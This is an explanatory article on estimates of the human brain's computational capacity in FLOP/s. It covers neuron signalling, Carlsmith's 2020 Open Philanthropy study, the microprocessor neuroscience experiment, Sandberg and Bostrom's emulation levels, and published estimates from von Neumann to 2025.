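# Estimates of the Computational Capacity of the Human Brain

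## Neurons, synapses and computer operations

An estimate of the human brain's computational capacity is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. Researchers have made these estimates since the 1950s, at first to compare the brain with early computers and later to forecast when machines might match it. The estimates range from around 10^11 (a hundred billion) operations per second to around 10^43. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives a narrower range of 10^12 to 10^28, which still spans a factor of ten thousand trillion. It also says that some of the estimates it reproduces do not look credible even on the surface.

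Better measurements would close only part of the gap between estimates, because the estimates measure different things. A low estimate may come from counting the pulses that brain cells send. The highest is the computation needed to simulate the brain molecule by molecule.

### How a signal crosses the brain

The brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and about as many other cells. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) treats the basics of how neurons signal as settled science but almost everything about how the brain as a whole processes information as unsettled. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the study.

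A neuron has a main body, the soma. Branches called dendrites grow out of the soma and receive most of the cell's input. A long fibre called the axon carries output away and splits at its end into many terminals. A synapse is the junction where a terminal meets another neuron, usually at a dendrite. At most synapses, a chemical carries the signal across a narrow gap between the two cells.

Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions (electrically charged atoms) different on the two sides. In a neuron at rest, this produces a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential, with the inside negative. When a neighbouring cell releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals across synapses, the molecules bind to receptors on a dendrite, ion channels open, and the voltage there shifts. The shift moves the neuron towards firing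 at an excitatory synapse and away from it at an inhibitory one. According to Calin-Jageman's neuroscience textbook chapter *Neurophysiology*, each shift lasts only a few milliseconds, so inputs add up only if they arrive close together.

A typical neuron in the brain or spinal cord has several thousand synaptic partners, and their effects combine. Sodium channels open where the axon leaves the soma if the membrane potential rises to a threshold, which *The Nervous System*, another textbook chapter, gives as −55 millivolts. Positive ions rush in and the voltage jumps, producing a brief electrical pulse called a spike, or action potential. Oregon State University's *Communication Between Neurons* compares the process to a light switch, because something has to start it but past a certain point the current runs by itself.

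Spikes are all-or-nothing, so more excitation makes a neuron fire more often but does not change the size or speed of each spike. This makes the brain easier to model, because a list of the times at which a neuron fired holds most of what it sent. The list may not hold everything, however, as Carlsmith cites recent evidence that processes in the axon other than firing or not firing can also affect what happens at the synapse.

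The spike travels down the axon and into all its branches, at up to 60 metres per second in the fastest human nerves. At each terminal it opens channels that let calcium in. The calcium can cause small sacs of neurotransmitter to merge with the membrane and empty into the gap between the neurons, though not every spike causes this. The molecules drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, where the sequence starts again. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event. A single spike in a neuron with 7,000 outgoing synapses therefore causes 7,000 synaptic events, which is why the number of synapses strongly affects estimates of the brain's computational capacity.

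Neurons can also fire without synaptic input. Sensory neurons respond to light, pressure or chemicals from outside, and most neurons occasionally fire spontaneously. Neurons can also influence one another through direct electrical junctions and through chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse.

### Weights and plasticity

Synapses differ in strength. Modellers usually represent each one's strength as a single number, the synaptic weight, which stands for the expected size of an arriving spike's effect on the receiving neuron's membrane potential. The weight is positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones.

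Suppose three synapses have weights of +4, +3 and −2, and the neuron fires when the total reaches 6. Spikes at the two excitatory synapses bring the total to 7, so the neuron fires. If a spike also arrives at the inhibitory synapse, the total is 5 and the neuron does not fire. Each time a spike arrives, a computer running this model fetches one weight from memory and adds it to a running total. This takes one arithmetic operation per synaptic event, which is about the least computation anyone proposes for a synapse.

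Synaptic weights also change, and the size and direction of the change depend on the past activity of the two neurons and on other factors. Neuroscientists call this synaptic plasticity. A neuron's general readiness to fire can change too (intrinsic plasticity), and over longer periods synapses form and disappear. Experience has lasting effects on the brain through these changes.

Calin-Jageman uses the sea slug *Tritonia* as a simple example of how experience changes a neural circuit. The slug escapes from sea stars by rhythmically arching and relaxing its back. Only five neurons in its central nervous system, together with sensory neurons in the skin, produce this movement. When the slug is touched gently and repeatedly, the sensory neurons excite the cells they connect to less and less, and the circuit gradually stops responding. After an injury, the same sensory neurons fire at a lower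 threshold and for longer, so the slug swims away more readily. A simulation without these changes could reproduce the swimming but not the learning. Including them requires computing new weights as well as using the old ones, and how much computation this adds is one of the larger uncertainties in brain estimates.

### What a FLOP is

Computers store many numbers in a form close to scientific notation, which represents 602,000,000 as 6.02 × 10^8, using a few significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. A floating-point number has the same two parts, in binary. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

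Precision is the number of digits a computer keeps for each number, which depends on how many bits (binary digits, each 0 or 1) it uses to store the number. A standard 64-bit number is accurate to about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number to about seven and a 16-bit number to about three. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so the same chip can process more of them per second. For comparison, Carlsmith uses the V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020. It performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, but less than a tenth of that with 64-bit numbers. Precision therefore matters when comparing a brain estimate with a computer's advertised speed, although a factor of ten or so is small compared with the disagreements about the brain.

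The word "operation" can refer to different amounts of computation. A FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps on single bits, and published estimates for the brain use calculations, instructions, synaptic operations or bits per second. Converting any of these to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how much arithmetic each unit represents.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, as kilometres measure a distance, and FLOP/s measures the speed of computation. (Many authors write "FLOPs" for the first and "FLOPS" for the second, which is easy to misread.) *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of the study, gives an example of converting one to the other. EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises the contents of pictures, needs about 10^9 FLOP for one image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the program would need 10 × 10^9,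 or 10^10, FLOP/s to keep up with them.

The distinction between total computation and speed matters most for training, the process by which an AI system acquires its abilities from data. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP per image, but its training took about 10^19 FLOP. A machine running at 10^14 FLOP/s would finish that training in 10^5 seconds, or 28 hours, and could then classify 10,000 images per second. Estimates of brain capacity are speeds, so they correspond to running a trained system and do not show how much computation it would take to produce one.

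FLOP/s measure only arithmetic speed, but a computer must also store its numbers and move them to the right place in time. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, the synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's figures assume enough memory and communication to keep the arithmetic units busy, so a real machine with the right number of FLOP/s could still fall short. The unit describes the computer that would have to do the brain's job and does not imply that neurons perform floating-point arithmetic.

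### A toy calculation

The most common way to reach a number is to multiply four inputs. Imagine a miniature brain of 1,000 neurons, each with 100 synapses. Every neuron fires once per second, and the computer spends one operation on each synaptic event:

1,000 neurons × 100 synapses per neuron × 1 spike per second × 1 operation per synaptic event = 100,000 operations per second

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 100,000 synapses. Multiplying by the third gives 100,000 synaptic events per second, and multiplying by the fourth converts those events into computation. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so the full calculation is 10^3 × 10^2 × 10^0 × 10^0 = 10^5.

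Small changes in method can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the programmer updates every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. Each synapse then requires 1,000 operations per second instead of one, and the total for the same miniature brain rises to 10^8. The original total also omits computing whether each neuron fires, for which Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. This would add 10^5 operations per second at the low end, doubling the original total, and 10^9 at the high end, making the original total negligible by comparison.

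Errors in the inputs multiply when the inputs do, so researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If each of the four inputs could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 10,000, but only if all four errors went in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, and the typical error of the product is then closer to a factor of 100. This is because the typical error in the exponent grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and the square root of four is two. The difference between 86 billion and 100 billion neurons hardly matters on this scale. The middle of a range also lies halfway between the exponents, so the middle of 10^13 to 10^17 is 10^15, while the ordinary average of the two ends, about 5 × 10^16, is near the top.

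The four inputs rest on different kinds of evidence, which vary greatly in quality. Anatomists estimate the number of neurons and the number of synapses per neuron by counting them in tissue samples. The firing rate comes from electrical recordings, and the brain's energy supply also limits it, since every spike uses energy. The number of operations per synaptic event depends on how much detail a model needs to behave as the brain does. Researchers investigate this through models of neurons, experiments on single cells, and studies of plasticity and the brain's other chemical signals. A few theorists maintain that the brain does something no computer can calculate, in which case no number of operations would be enough.

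The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows the limits of counting neurons and synapses. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. A wiring map omits how strong each connection is and what each neuron does with its input. A neuron's response to its input is very hard to measure in any animal because no instrument can record all of its synapses at once. Even complete access to a brain's parts might not be enough to explain how it works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every part, and the methods did not yield a meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

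Because there is so little evidence, estimates depend heavily on where one places the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith spoke to started with simple neuron models that had had some success and wanted a reason to add detail, while others started with the full biophysical complexity of the cell and wanted a reason to leave anything out. Given the same evidence, the two groups' estimates can differ by several orders of magnitude.

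Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of estimate. A mechanistic estimate adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A functional estimate starts with the FLOP/s of a machine that already does the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales that figure up to the whole brain. A limit estimate sets an upper bound using the brain's energy consumption and the least energy that the laws of physics allow for erasing one bit of information. A communication estimate starts from the amount of information that the brain moves between its parts, which reflects the number of neurons, their connections and their firing rates, and infers how much computation is likely to go with it.

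## What it means for a computer to match the brain

An estimate in FLOP/s depends on what counts as matching a brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. People can build bridges from bricks, but the question has no answer until someone says what the bricks have to do. In the same way, "the FLOP/s of the brain" could mean four things:

- the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method
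- the FLOP/s needed to perform them in a brain-like way
- the FLOP/s needed by a system that people could actually find through training or engineering
- a rating like the one a manufacturer gives a chip

Few published estimates specify which of these they mean.

### Performing the same tasks

Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One example is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as an average referee's. A computer matches the brain at this task if it produces such a review in time, whatever happens inside it. Carlsmith uses this meaning in his own estimates, which give a number of FLOP/s that is sufficient but may be far more than the minimum needed.

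Estimating how many FLOP/s a computer needs to match the brain raises two difficulties. Neurons don't compute in floating-point operations, so researchers must first work out how many FLOP/s would do the same job. Even if that number is sufficient, a more efficient design might need far fewer.

A sufficient budget can be much larger than the minimum. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer needs one FLOP. This may be an unfair test, because the brain did not evolve to multiply large numbers. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. The brain's budget would then be near the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. There are also reasons to expect waste, since the brain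 evolved with slow, unreliable cells and a limited energy supply, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch.

Even if we knew the minimum FLOP/s needed to match the brain, we would still know little about when people will build a machine that does. They would need at least that many FLOP/s and also the right program, which may take a long time to find.

### Working like a brain

Requiring the machine to work like a brain rules out many shortcuts and makes neuroscience more directly relevant, but it is hard to decide how brain-like the machine has to be. A program might divide its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, but run each half in a maximally efficient way that resembles nothing in biology. Few people would call that a simulation of a brain. Requiring a simulation of every molecule seems far too strict, and there is no obvious standard between these two extremes.

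With a precise list of requirements, one can estimate the computation needed to match the brain. The list could include a unit for every neuron, realistic wiring and realistic firing rates, but leave out individual ion channels. A different list would give a different estimate, and it is hard to justify choosing one list over another. Carlsmith gives a median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for a model with units and connections corresponding to every neuron and synapse, but admits that the choice of model is somewhat arbitrary.

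Another option is to ask how many FLOP/s it would take to run the brain's own algorithm, the series of steps by which it turns inputs into outputs. This assumes that the brain has only one. There are several correct descriptions of how an old games chip runs *Donkey Kong*: it follows the game's instructions, adds binary numbers, operates logic gates, and switches transistors. Reproducing each of these would take a different number of FLOP/s.

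Nick Beckstead, who also commented on Carlsmith's study, suggested a stricter rule, that every state of the program must correspond to a state of the brain, and every transition between states to a transition in the brain. This excludes the program with the unbiological hemispheres. Carlsmith thinks something similar might work, but worries that the answer will depend on which steps one treats as basic, because the rule does not apply to what happens inside a basic step.

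### Findable systems and chip ratings

The most useful number for forecasting would be the FLOP/s used by the first human-built systems that match human performance. Carlsmith prefers this to other versions that depend on which systems can be found, such as those that imagine a search process like evolution or an engineer as skilled as evolution. Those versions are hard to define, and neuroscientists have little reason to think about them. But estimating the FLOP/s of the first human-built systems requires predicting which training methods will produce which abilities, and with how much data.

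One could rate the brain like a chip by counting its operations, but the total would depend on what one chose to count. The brain opens and closes many more ion channels per second than it has synaptic events, for example. Counting only literal arithmetic does not help much, because although the summing of inputs on a neuron's membrane may resemble addition, other processes might take several FLOPs to imitate. Choosing which of them to imitate again requires deciding how brain-like the model must be.

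A chip's FLOP/s rating limits what even a perfect programmer could do with it. Carlsmith finds a similar measure promising for the brain, namely the smallest number of FLOP/s sufficient for any useful task that someone could program the brain to perform. This definition gives the right answer for a real chip, but using it for the brain requires deciding what counts as programming. If only teaching counts, the brain's existing ways of learning limit the result. If surgeons may rewire neurons at will, they could end up with a different device.

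### Choosing a level of description

The V100 graphics processor, whose true speed is known, shows how badly a count of parts can go wrong. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick:

2 × 10^10 transistors × 10^9 ticks per second × 1 FLOP = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. A single FLOP takes many transistors working together, but the calculation counts each transistor as if it did arithmetic by itself.

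Simulating a chip transistor by transistor is similarly wasteful. The 6502, a processor from the 1970s, originally ran at about a million ticks per second. One simulation of its transistors reached only a thousand ticks per second on a computer running at about a billion, so the computer used about a million of its own ticks to simulate each tick of the 6502.

If synapses are to the brain roughly what transistors are to the V100, then estimates based on synapses are much too high. But dividing them by 200,000 isn't justified, because that figure comes from knowing how the V100 works.

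An estimate can also be too low. Suppose an observer mistakes a block of circuits for a simple switch and budgets one FLOP per tick for it, when it performs 64 multiplications in that time. The estimate is then 64 times too low, and a model limited to that budget will not work. One FLOP per synaptic event would also be too little if dendrites or molecules inside the cell do important computation that the model omits. Counting parts therefore can't establish that a budget is either sufficient or necessary, whereas building a working model is enough to prove that its budget is sufficient, even if the model is wasteful.

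### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Finding the right level would be easier if neuroscientists could identify it from recordings. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip's silicon and traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, but studied only the start-up of each because the simulation was too slow to play them.

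They first disabled transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that a particular game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

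Other methods also found patterns that were real but misleading. Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which others found some true connections but missed an obvious one. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals revealed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but not how it processes instructions.

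The wiring diagram was more useful because it made the simulation possible. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, but neuroscientists do not know this for each neuron. The experiment therefore shows that simulating a system is different from understanding it. Simulation can identify a sufficient amount of computation without any understanding of the system, but finding a much smaller amount usually requires knowing what the parts are for.

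The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* questioned the damage experiment because the chip's designers never assigned transistors to particular games. This is true, but Jonas and Kording had themselves called the result grossly misleading, and they worry that a neuroscientist studying a brain would have no design documents to consult. They agreed that the test would have worked better if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a perspective article in *Neuron*, similarly recommends that researchers begin with precise hypotheses and carefully designed tasks, because low-level data alone rarely explain behaviour.

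Another objection is that the brain may not be organised like a chip. Engineers understand the 6502 as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised that way, as NeuWrite West's version of the article points out. In the blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), SelfAwarePatterns asked whether the brain has any layer of software comparable to a game, and argued that partial understanding is still useful. Jonas and Kording also list large differences between brains and chips, including that a neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. These differences limit what the experiment can show about brains, but the methods still failed on a system that was smaller, free of noise and completely open to inspection.

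### Problems with FLOP/s as a unit

Carlsmith chose FLOP/s partly because Open Philanthropy's research on the cost of training AI systems needed brain estimates in that unit. FLOP/s suits some features of the brain poorly. An analog circuit, which represents numbers as continuously varying quantities, can add two currents by joining two wires. A digital computer needs many transistors to add the same numbers. If the brain relies on physical shortcuts of this kind, a process that uses almost none of its resources could take many FLOPs to simulate.

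Noise may instead reduce the computation needed to match the brain. Individual neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use a large group of them to represent a quantity that a digital computer can store once. Tiny differences in a brain's state can also grow until its future activity is unpredictable, but Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom have pointed out that the brain functions despite constant random disturbance. A simulation can therefore perform as well as a particular brain without reproducing its exact activity.

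Memory is a separate limit, and Izhikevich's simulation ran short of it. A V100 holds about 3 × 10^10 bytes, so storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Even 3,000 of them could perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, hundreds of times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. On these figures, memory would determine how many chips the machine needs, and much of their computing capacity could go unused. The chips would also have to exchange data quickly, which is why some researchers prefer a measure of communication such as TEPS (traversed edges per second), the rate at which a computer follows connections in a large network.

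Memory can partly replace arithmetic. In principle, a program could store the right response to every possible input in a table and calculate almost nothing, although the table would be impossibly large. A FLOP/s requirement therefore makes sense only with a reasonable limit on memory.

FLOP/s also don't measure how much of a computation runs in parallel and how much runs in sequence. A brain a thousand times smaller than a human's but a thousand times faster could have the same FLOP/s without the same abilities. A computer with many slow processors can have a high total FLOP/s and still fail at a task whose steps must happen quickly one after another.

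Better software can make up for slower hardware. AI Impacts represents this with curves that join the combinations of hardware and software that perform equally well. The brain is a single point on one of these curves, so even if we measured its hardware perfectly, we would not know how much hardware a machine with different software needs.

### Whether the brain is a computer

Some scientists object to describing the brain as a computer. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap defend the description, defining a computer as physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function (any function that a step-by-step procedure can work out). A person with pencil, paper and enough time can follow any program a laptop can run. Artificial neural networks can in theory do the same, and real neurons are probably at least as capable. The brain is literally a computer on this definition, and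 a machine made of DNA could be one too. The brain is clearly not a computer if the word means a device that works through instructions in sequence like a laptop, so Richards and Lillicrap conclude that the dispute is about how to define "computer".

Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, replies that the phrase "in theory" in their definition obscures the important part. A pile of electronic components could in theory compute anything if someone assembled it correctly, but it is not a computer, because nobody can give it instructions. Brette argues that a computer must be programmable and that nothing programs the brain. Evolution only selects random changes, and learning cannot change the brain arbitrarily. A cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess. Brette accepts that an educated person doing long multiplication is a computer in a trivial sense, but sees no reason to assume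 that perception or movement works the same way.

Brette also distinguishes an algorithm from a model. The planets obey laws that a computer can simulate, but they do not carry out a series of elementary operations. The same may be true of a neuron's voltage.

Estimates based on task performance depend little on whether the brain runs algorithms. A computer could reproduce what a brain does either way, just as it can simulate planets that are not computers. It would matter a great deal, however, if some brain processes were not computable at all, which is a separate claim. Brette's argument is a bigger problem for two of the other meanings. If the brain has no algorithm, nobody can count the FLOP/s needed to run it. Rating a brain by its best possible program also has no clear meaning if nobody can program a brain.

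### Consciousness, identity and the body

Matching task performance concerns only inputs and outputs. Carlsmith leaves open whether a machine that matched the brain in this sense would be conscious, whether its interests would matter morally, and whether a copy of someone's brain would be the same person.

Shiller (2026) encounters the same gap in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which tries to predict how many AI systems will have traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, that make them candidates for moral consideration. Counting operations avoids having to decide where one mind ends and another begins, but someone still has to interpret the total. One model on one group of chips might converse as a hundred different virtual friends, and we could not determine from its FLOP/s whether it was one individual or a hundred. FLOP/s also don't measure welfare, which might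 not increase in proportion to computation.

The estimates also cover only the brain's part in a task. Playing tennis, for example, also takes muscles and eyes, and some of the processing behind a movement may happen outside the brain. A computer with enough FLOP/s to replace a player's brain would still need a body to play.

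## Published estimates from von Neumann to the 2020s

The earliest estimate in Carlsmith's review of the literature is a by-product of a calculation about memory. The mathematician von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, wanted to know how much information a person might store in a lifetime. He supposed that a receptor, his term for a sensory neuron, takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second, and he counted each impression as one bit. He then treated all 10^10 nerve cells as receptors:

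10^10 nerve cells × 14 bits per second = 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second

Assuming that people never truly forget anything, von Neumann multiplied an input of 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second by the 2 × 10^9 seconds in a 60-year life and estimated a memory capacity of 2.8 × 10^20 bits.

The intermediate figure, 1.4 × 10^11, is a rate of input and makes no allowance for what the cells do with the information, though later authors list it as an estimate of the brain's processing. Von Neumann also wrote that if a cell responds only to certain combinations of its synapses, one should count synapses instead of cells, which might multiply the number of working parts by 10 to 100. In a foreword to the 2012 edition of von Neumann's book, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil calls the 14 inputs per second too low by at least three orders of magnitude. He gives 10^16 operations per second as one of the more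 conservative estimates of what it would take to simulate the brain's functions.

### Counting synaptic events

Most estimates since the late 1980s start from synapses. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synaptic operations per second. Unusually, he also checked the result using a second method.

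Merkle estimated that the brain's energy supply allows about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful computation. Each time an impulse moves one millimetre along an insulated axon, the cell must recharge that stretch of membrane, which by his calculation takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. Ten watts is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 of these steps per second. Textbooks did not normally give the average distance between synapses on a signal's path, so he estimated it from how quickly people recognise images. Recognition can take about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses with a delay of one millisecond each. In that time the signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so each one-millimetre step corresponds to one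 synaptic operation.

The two results are better supported than most estimates because they use largely different measurements and differ by only a factor of five. But both count synaptic events, without establishing how much computation each event performs. Merkle also scaled up from the retina, as the roboticist Hans Moravec had done, and got only 10^12 to 10^14. The lower figure did not surprise him, because the operation he counted there, adding two continuously varying quantities, seemed to him more powerful than a synaptic operation. His final estimate was 10^13 to 10^16.

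Other authors used the same multiplication and got very different answers, several of which Carlsmith quotes with their inputs. In 1996 Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, took 10^10 neurons with 10^3 synapses each, firing 10 times per second, which gave 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers handled numbers in 64-bit words, and arrived at about 10^12 FLOP/s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used larger inputs in 1998 and multiplied by the number of bits in a signal:

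10^11 neurons × 5 × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 100 spikes per second × 5 bits per spike = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 and counted each bit as one operation, whereas Freitas had counted 64 bits as one operation.

In 1999, Kurzweil assigned 200 calculations per second to each of 10^14 connections, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one firing per second to get 10^15 FLOP/s, and warned of many poorly understood complications. Carlsmith thinks that many of the firing rates in this literature are too high. He also points out that the estimates share a method, so if its assumption of one operation per synaptic event is badly wrong, they are all unreliable, however many authors have used it.

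### Adding more detail

Some authors kept the count of synaptic events but assumed more computation for each. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions between inputs inside a dendrite. With 10^16 events per second, this gave 10^19 calculations per second, which he offered as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's brain. He based his event rate on the five milliseconds a connection needs to reset, so he assumed every connection worked at nearly full speed all the time.

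In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar assumed 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and an average firing rate of 5 Hz, which give 1.2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second. He added the computation for changes in the receiving cell's membrane, for learning and for determining when the cell fires, and reached a lower bound of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 50 FLOPs per event. Sarpeshkar's lower bound is three times Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, even though he assumed a firing rate 40 times lower.

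Martins and colleagues (2012) considered different types of neuron in different brain regions and estimated that synapses process 4.3 × 10^15 spikes and 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second, or about 13 bits per spike. Their method accounts for anatomy more carefully than a single average would, but the result is in bits, and converting it to FLOP/s would require the same sort of arbitrary choice that made Freitas's and Bostrom's estimates differ.

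Three much higher estimates nearly agree. The philosopher Paul Thagard got 10^21 calculations per second in 2002 by treating the proteins inside neurons as processors. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers got 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2015 by including possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the cell. Jack Tuszynski also got 10^21, based on microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. The agreement is little evidence that the figure is right, because each author added a different mechanism. If all three were right about their own mechanism, the correct total would be higher than any of them gave.

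### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of emulation

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop on whole brain emulation, which would involve scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In the resulting report, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) listed eleven levels of detail at which such a model might work, adapting a scheme by John Fiala, one of the participants. They estimated the computation for eight of these levels by multiplying the number of items to track, the FLOPs needed to update each item, and the number of updates per second.

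| Level | What the model adds | Items | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spikes and the changing states of synapses | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small sections of each cell | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
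| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Positions of the complexes within the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* gives no figures for levels 1 and 2, which describe the brain as large functional modules, or for level 11, which covers quantum interactions. The estimated computing requirement increases most between levels 9 and 10. A model of single molecules has 10,000 times as many items to track and must update them a billion times as often, because molecules move quickly.

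Choosing a level of detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer's logic operations do not depend on the fine details of its electric currents, so another machine can reproduce the operations without simulating the currents. In a turbulent fluid, small movements keep affecting large ones, so a simulation cannot safely leave them out. Emulation requires the brain to have a level below which details can be ignored, but nobody knows where that level is or whether it exists.

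The organisers informally polled the workshop, and the consensus appeared to be that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, which the table lists at 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9.

The poll did not use a representative sample of neuroscientists. The institute invited experts from computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology, and the report names 13 participants, including Merkle and Freitas, who had both already published estimates. People who accept an invitation to spend two days planning brain emulation are probably more likely than their colleagues to think it possible, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects. The poll also concerned copying an individual brain, which may require more detail than matching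 its task performance.

Even so, the Future of Humanity Institute later cited the consensus in the workshop poll as the basis for a distribution in a forecasting model. The model picks the required level at random from this distribution, which is centred near detailed electrophysiology and has a variance of one level. Moving from level 5 to level 6 alone multiplies the FLOP/s by 1,000.

### Carlsmith's interviews

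Carlsmith's study is best read as a survey of existing arguments and expert opinion, since he took no new measurements. He thanks 33 outside experts for talking with him, listing 25 of them under neuroscience, and he published conversation notes that the experts had approved. He gave weight to their intuitions and to factual claims he had not checked himself.

He did not try to make the group representative. Its membership depended partly on who was willing to talk, whom other experts recommended, and who had a connection to people he knew. He thinks these effects plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. The group also overlaps with the earlier literature. It includes Sandberg; Robin Hanson, an economist who attended the 2007 workshop; and Eric Drexler, who had argued for 10^15 FLOP/s by comparing AI systems with parts of the brain.

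Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. These are subjective probabilities, and they are compatible with a chance of around 40% that the requirement lies in the million-fold range between the two figures. He finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, but adds that it is generally easier to show that a given computing speed is enough than that it is necessary.

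His 10^15 is a thousand times lower than the figure for the least computationally demanding level the workshop favoured. Part of the gap comes from the difference between performing a brain's tasks and copying a particular brain. Another part comes from how operations are counted. At level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection 1,000 times per second whether or not a spike arrives, the same choice that multiplied the miniature brain's total by 1,000.

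### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) derived a higher estimate from a new model. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged on the surface of a sphere and found that many groups settled into long repeating patterns of electrical activity. The pattern depended on when each neuron first fired, so they suggest that the brain stores and processes information in such patterns. To estimate the brain's capacity in FLOP/s, they assigned several floating-point operations either to each spike output or to the amount of memory the brain can use per unit of time. The two conversions gave maximum values of 1.72 × 10^18 and 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

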